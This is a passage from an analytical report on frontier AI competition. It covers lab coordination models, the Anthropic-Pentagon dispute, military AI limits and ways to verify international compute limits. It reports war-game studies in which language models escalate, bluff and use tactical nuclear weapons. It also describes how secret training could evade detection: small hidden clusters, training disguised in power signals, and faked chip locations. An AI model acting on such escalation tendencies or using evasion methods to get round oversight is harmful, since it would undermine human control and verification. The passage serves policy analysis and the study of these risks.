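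The ideal common rule is also close to a halt, since a lab with 100,000 chips would use only 60 of them to make its models more capable. Gan chose the pace that maximises the labs' combined expected profits at the end of the takeoff period. That leaves out what patients or customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years for better AI, and what everyone outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe. I would not use 69 months as a target, but the gap between how much one lab would slow down alone and how much all would slow down together follows from incentives that are easy to recognise in the companies' own policies.

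In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would not fall further because the labs would respond by using all their remaining compute for capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be about 4%. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor who finds a broken control could persuade a company to stop, as OpenAI did in September.

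Gan finds one other way to slow the labs, which is for all of them to publish every advance immediately, so that none could get ahead by hurrying. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### The proposal for agreed limits

Two months after signing the accord, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They also defend competition between companies because it drives progress and helps prevent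 a concentration of power.

Limits on AI capability require a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A lab can also change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. Finally, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which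 could be more dangerous.

The figures for OpenAI's older models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to cheat but might be harder to turn into a clear rule. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it could not tell whether its models had crossed capability thresholds, and labs could have the same trouble with a shared limit.

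Competition also affects how much labs reveal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki, who admits that publishing OpenAI's figures helps its competitors but considers shared safety measures more important. Anthropic was more guarded when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts.

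In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would collapse because each lab could gain by breaking it. But the labs in that model choose their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can watch each other may choose to go slowly, and shared measurements would bring real labs closer to that situation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI-led research, oversight and the use of compute. Anthropic says it would expect these figures to shift if labs coordinated their pace, which implies that it is not developing AI as it would under an agreement.

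### Can safety win customers?

Safety can also be good for business. Customers do not want a model that leaks their data or breaks into other companies' systems, so a developer with a good safety record may attract more of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". Frankness about the danger does not appear to have ruined Anthropic's commercial outlook. According to Basu, the company's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

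Anthropic also hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's precautions. This partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. A company that develops a cheap, effective safeguard can therefore improve the whole industry without a treaty.

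However, customers mostly reward safety they notice. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its records private, but it has little reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the risk of human extinction, because people who paid nothing would benefit too. Companies can also weaken standards by copying each other. OpenAI and Anthropic now both make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do, although there is no evidence that either copied the other.

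### Laws that bind every competitor

A law reduces the disadvantage of being careful, because competitors have to obey it too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives these details.

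Under these laws, a company can no longer get ahead by having no safety framework or by keeping a serious accident secret. Companies also learn more about each other, which could provide some of the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises require. But each company still decides much of what its framework says, and a framework that makes an exception when competitors are careless would still count. The fines are also small, with New York's maximum for a first violation set at $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

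Neither law limits how fast companies develop AI, and Gan notes that turning the accord's four layers into law would not do so either. A law that set a maximum pace would be a common rule in Gan's sense. Companies could slow down by obeying it, without making a private agreement that might break antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of cooperation between rivals.

A domestic law would not bind foreign developers, though. Even the milder common rule in Gan's model would delay the labs by 12 months, longer than the seven-month American lead.

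## Whether military rivalry loosens limits on AI in war

Governments both regulate and buy AI, and a defence ministry may want a company to remove a safeguard rather than add one. Limits on military AI mostly concern which decisions people must make, such as whether to fire at a target or use a nuclear weapon. These limits do not restrict how capable AI can become, but they show how willing states are to restrain themselves while they compete.

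### How rivalry could weaken restraint

Suppose a ship detects an incoming missile 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile takes 100 seconds to arrive, and at 1,500 metres per second it takes 20. An officer who needs 15 seconds to confirm each target could confirm six of the slower missiles in time but only one of the faster ones. Navies already let some defensive guns fire automatically for this reason. If one side used AI to attack faster, the other would have a reason to remove people from more of its own decisions.

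A state may also automate because it fears that its rival already has. From outside, a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, because they differ only in software. This creates a security dilemma, since neither side can reassure the other by showing its weapons. A state might also loosen its rules to catch up with a rival that is actually behind.

Suppliers come under pressure too. If a company refuses to let an army use its model for some purpose, the army can buy from a competitor. The company may then lose a contract without changing what the army does.

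Armed forces have their own reasons for caution, though. Commanders don't want weapons that attack their own side, as American Patriot missile batteries did in Iraq in 2003, when they mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. China's Communist Party also insists on absolute control over the army, and a weapon that chose its own targets could undermine that control. Rivalry is therefore likely to weaken restraint most where a few seconds decide the outcome, and least where waiting carries little risk and a mistake could destroy the state that made it.

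### What the two militaries plan

In January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. It describes military AI as a race and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It also requires every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the clause appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

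The strategy is the most direct evidence that rivalry loosens limits, because it openly trades some safety for speed. But it is a plan, and the armed forces may use AI more cautiously in practice. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The military said that people made the final decisions in the Iran conflict.

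China's 2019 defence white paper says that war is becoming "intelligentized", and Chinese strategists write about using AI to help commanders decide faster than their enemies. China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons with several extreme features at once, including being impossible to stop after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon. China and the United States both promise human control while trying to speed up their decisions, and neither reveals enough for the other to judge how it balances the two.

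### Companies that changed their rules

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they argued democracies should lead. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of them.

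These decisions fit the theory that military rivalry weakens companies' limits on AI in war. But defence contracts are also lucrative, and a company that wants them has good reason to cite national security. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each motive mattered.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". These restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

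In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the first by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the second by arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

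When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

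Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to enforce them.

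On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons included Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's safeguards, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. A Pentagon official wrote that the incident raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

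Anthropic went to court on 9 March with evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company.

The dispute is good evidence of the pressure on suppliers, since being able to buy from another company made Hegseth's threat stronger. It is weaker evidence about rivalry with China, because Trump's stated complaint was that a company wanted to dictate how the military fights, and a government with no foreign rival might have said the same.

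The government's position has some merit. Elected leaders have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how a country fights, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might object during a war. But "all lawful uses" leaves a lot to the Pentagon's discretion. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote the main rules about them and can rewrite them.

### Two courts and two laws

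On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

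On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly than the law in the California case. The majority held that under the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk, even with good motives, if it shapes a product in ways that deny the customer some of its functions. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever.

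Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as applying to deliberate, deceptive acts such as sabotage, not to a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that under a broader reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California court found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism, while the appeals court found that it was responding to the rejected contract term. Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with how the California court applied the narrower law.

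On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The designation remains in force for now.

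If the appeals court's reasoning survives, it could discourage developers from building certain safeguards into military AI. A control method might rely partly on training a model to refuse dangerous orders, whoever gives them. The Pentagon could treat such a refusal as a security risk, even if the developer had described it openly.

### The limits that states have accepted

The laws of war already apply to AI. They forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon an army uses. States have added several limits on AI or autonomy specifically, but none lets one state inspect another's weapons.

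| Limit | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Human judgement over the use of force, and reviews of some autonomous weapons | Yes, within the US military, but the Pentagon can change it |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Accountability within a human chain of command | No |
| REAIM summit documents (2023, 2024, 2026) | Responsible military use of AI | No |
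| UN talks on autonomous weapons | A possible treaty | No treaty is in force |
| US-China statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No |

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the only one of these limits with a working procedure behind it. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need, which is when pressure from a rival would be greatest.

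The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 20 countries endorsed it early on, according to Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions*. The number later passed 50, but China and Russia stayed out. The declaration may help friendly armies adopt similar standards, but it does not reassure either side about its main rival.

Support for the REAIM summits, a series of meetings on responsible military AI, has fallen. The United States and China both backed the first statement, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign (GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor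 China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries, Reuters reported.

The rivalry theory predicts this, but there are other explanations. The later documents were more specific, so signing them meant giving up more. The Trump administration also opposes international AI rules in general, including those unrelated to war.

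Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their main approach would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging the negotiators to finish their work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

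The negotiators had to report to a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so any one military power can block a text. Even a new protocol adopted at that conference could not be in force yet, because a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. It would bind only the states that joined, and checking compliance would be difficult because an army could switch a weapon from supervised to autonomous with a software update after the inspectors left.

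In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (*Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*). China had resisted saying this publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. The promise is credible even without inspectors, because neither leader would want a computer to start a nuclear war. But it covers only the decision to launch, so an AI that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still mislead the person deciding.

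Officials could have used the statement as a starting point for rules on such warning systems. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommended in May 2026 that experts from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations. It noted that no AI talks had followed Trump and Xi's meeting in October 2025. China has also refused to negotiate over the size of its expanding nuclear arsenal. But according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), the two leaders could still discuss how AI might escalate a nuclear crisis.

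### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached on 19 November 2026 covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its meaning is unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [AI] makes", according to AsiaOne. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that people must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose whom to kill, the attack might satisfy the narrower rule but break the broader one.

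Requiring a person to be "involved" is also a weak limit. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. If the report is right, a person can approve every strike without checking much.

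China's official account does not mention military decisions. Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That phrase could include weapons, but it could equally refer to AI escaping its developers. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

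Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. This may be true of nuclear launches and other decisions that leaders want to make themselves. It is harder to believe for air defence or drone warfare, where waiting for a person to decide could mean losing. Rivalry seems to have made the two powers less willing to accept precise new limits, though vague promises remain easy to make. There is much less evidence that either power has let AI start major attacks on its own.

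### Language models in simulated crises

How much human control matters depends partly on what AI would do without it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time run eight invented countries. In each of 14 turns, the model chose every country's actions from 27 kinds, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the results. The team tested five models ten times in each of three scenarios, starting with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

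Actions that eased tension scored −2, neutral ones scored 0, and more aggressive ones scored up to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps, and often started arms races. Even in the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent and unpredictable model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and more helpful.

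These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The study also had no human players, so it is hard to say whether the models were unusually aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) partly addressed this by comparing models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices differed in many details.

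Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose what to announce and what to do. It could bluff by announcing one action and taking another. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

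At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. No model surrendered or made a real concession, although the models sometimes reduced the violence.

If the games were a random sample, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate between about 76% and nearly 100%. The design of Payne's study raises more doubt than the small number of games. The models played characters in a fictional contest that rewarded winning, and may have treated it as a game. The study also had no matching group of human players, and stronger models have appeared since.

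GPT-5.2 was restrained and did badly in games with no fixed end. When it faced a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won most of its games. A military that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could therefore badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis, when there is pressure to decide quickly.

Leaders with only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may rely on a language model's advice. This is a more likely danger than a model launching the weapons itself, which no government has proposed allowing. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne tested how people respond to such advice.

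## Whether a secret project would be detected in time

States take each other's promises about military AI on trust. A limit on frontier AI development would need verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others comply, because a state that secretly broke the limit might gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors would also have to detect a violation early enough for other states to respond.

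*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the earliest detailed systems. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model being trained, and the developer would keep enough records to prove to inspectors which training run had produced that copy. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Ordinary home computers would be exempt.

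*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks for precedents in nuclear inspections. Like AI inspectors, nuclear inspectors have to check both governments and companies, protect secrets, and track equipment with peaceful uses, against well-funded opponents. Baker thought that for AI, states would accept only checks that were less costly than those for nuclear weapons, because they considered AI a lower priority, though that could change.

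Nuclear verification also relies on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no similar method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Most proposals therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | State of readiness |
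|---|---|---|---|
| Production and ownership records | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Partial records exist; a global register is a proposal |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Undeclared sites | Could start now |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large sites | Small or well-hidden sites | In use |
| Power meters at data centres | Training at a declared site | Some disguised training | Tested in simulation |
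| Devices that record data traffic | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Chips without the device | Designs |
| Security features inside chips | Details of what a chip has run | Older chips and chips someone has tampered with | Basic versions exist |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that insiders know about | Small, loyal teams | In use in other fields |

### Counting chips

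Following chips from the factory is easier than finding them later. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in production, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train a model together. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips might eventually report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and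 anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

The chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, but it would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. Governments would have to declare their chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared ones. If tracking then stopped smugglers from adding to the hidden stock, the search would get easier as old chips failed.

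### Finding a hidden site

Researchers outside government can already learn a lot about large data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15% of the world's frontier chips when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

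Satellites work well for detecting sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These sites need large cooling systems that look out of place on a small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was very small, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the pattern to hold generally, because smaller data centres have much the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings.

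Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one. There were perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many other businesses use that much power.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government had hidden a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

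A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half speed would perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second. It would pass the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft agreement in a little over two days, so inspectors would almost certainly have to find the cluster before the run started. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster more than seven months, which would give inspectors a much better chance of finding it before the run finished.

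### Checking what declared chips are doing

After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so it makes a data centre's power use rise and fall more regularly than answering users' requests does.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model under that disguise took about two to four times as much computing.

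The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so monitoring 1,000 honest data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre with many chips.

A power meter cannot show which model someone is training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors might later check this record by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted and seeing whether the results matched. They would then add up the chips' working hours to check that too few were unaccounted for to allow a violation.

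These accounts would have to be almost complete. If inspectors could explain 95% of the work done by 10,000 H100s, the other 5% would be equivalent to 500 chips running all year. At half speed, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, eight times MIRI's limit. To keep the unexplained work below the limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3% of the total. A limit of 10^26 would leave much more room for error.

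Some simpler controls need less information. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can move between small groups of chips, so that each group can run models for users but the groups cannot train a large model together. Under MIRI's agreement, if inspectors could not be confident about how some chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues include this rule because better monitoring may not be ready in time. The rule would work today, but people would lose the benefits of those chips.

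Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this view while assuming that AI would become much more efficient and that developers could easily spread training across many sites. However, they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

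### People who know about the project

A large secret project needs researchers, engineers and officials, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US financial regulator already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors interview staff at chemical plants. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever used that right.

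These methods are especially important for limits on research, which leaves few physical traces. Scher cites an analysis of the techniques used to build two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in a small test fail at scale.

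Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing limits on research, some of which only help prevent violations. Permanent auditors could work inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear plants since 1978. AI could search a company's code for forbidden research without showing the rest to foreign inspectors, though someone would have to check that the company hadn't fooled it. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. The systems are also easy to copy and move.

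Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three monitor chips, through features inside them, devices that record their data traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Suppose each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation in a given year. Together they would expose it with probability

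1 − 0.7^6

or about 88%. But the chip-based layers cannot monitor chips that inspectors don't know about. At a hidden site only the other three would work, and the chance would fall to 66%. It would be lower still if the same loyal staff could deceive both the interviewers and the spies. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, whereas many of the chip-based methods still needed building or testing when they wrote.

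### When inspections make a state less safe

Even if inspections work, a government may refuse them because they would also reveal other information. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals keep arming, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

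In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another wants to stop it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough that the first state is better off complying. But it may also expose that state's military weaknesses. If it exposes too many, the monitoring state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but any inspections that provide more than a 40% chance would reveal too much. No level of monitoring would then satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed nothing else of value, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

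Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s and early 2000s even after it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies and air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspections. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the few cases where inspections seemed to pose little risk to security, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

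AI is easier to inspect in some ways, because large data centres are few and most belong to private companies, so a visit need not expose a military base. But an inspector might learn how to steal a valuable model or discover what an intelligence agency was doing with it. A rival planning sabotage could also use a register of chips to choose targets. The United States and China would probably accept chip counts more readily than searches of researchers' notes and code, which could reveal the discoveries that keep a developer ahead.

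Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites and using equipment that confirms compliance without revealing the underlying data. These measures would reduce the conflict between openness and security if both sides trusted the equipment. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a further difficulty is that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, governments want to limit the military competition without losing the civilian benefits.

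### Why limits on compute weaken

If training keeps getting three times as efficient every year, a task that needs 100,000 chips today will need

100,000 / 3^3 ≈ 3,700

after three years. A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but one with 3,700 is well below the size that satellites can reliably find. After five years the task would need only about 400 chips. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new ones does.

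Limits on research could slow the decline. Scher guesses that banning frontier research would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level. If the rate of improvement also fell to a tenth of its previous level, the same task would still need about 72,000 chips after three years. But progress might not slow that much, since the people who carried on could be unusually capable or have AI to help them.

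Running AI is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributed part of it to more efficient methods. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also contribute to these figures, so the number of chips needed for a task may not fall as fast. Even so, a secret project with a fixed budget could run many more AI researchers than it could a year earlier.

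According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An inspector who counted only the operations chips could perform would therefore underestimate how much AI work they could do.

Open-weight models make timely detection harder, because a secret project can start from the best one available. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a home graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. Those models still come from developers with large clusters, so a halt would cut off most of the supply of better ones.

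### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader and learns partly from its own research and partly from the leader's discoveries. Copying slows as the gap closes, so if the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six.

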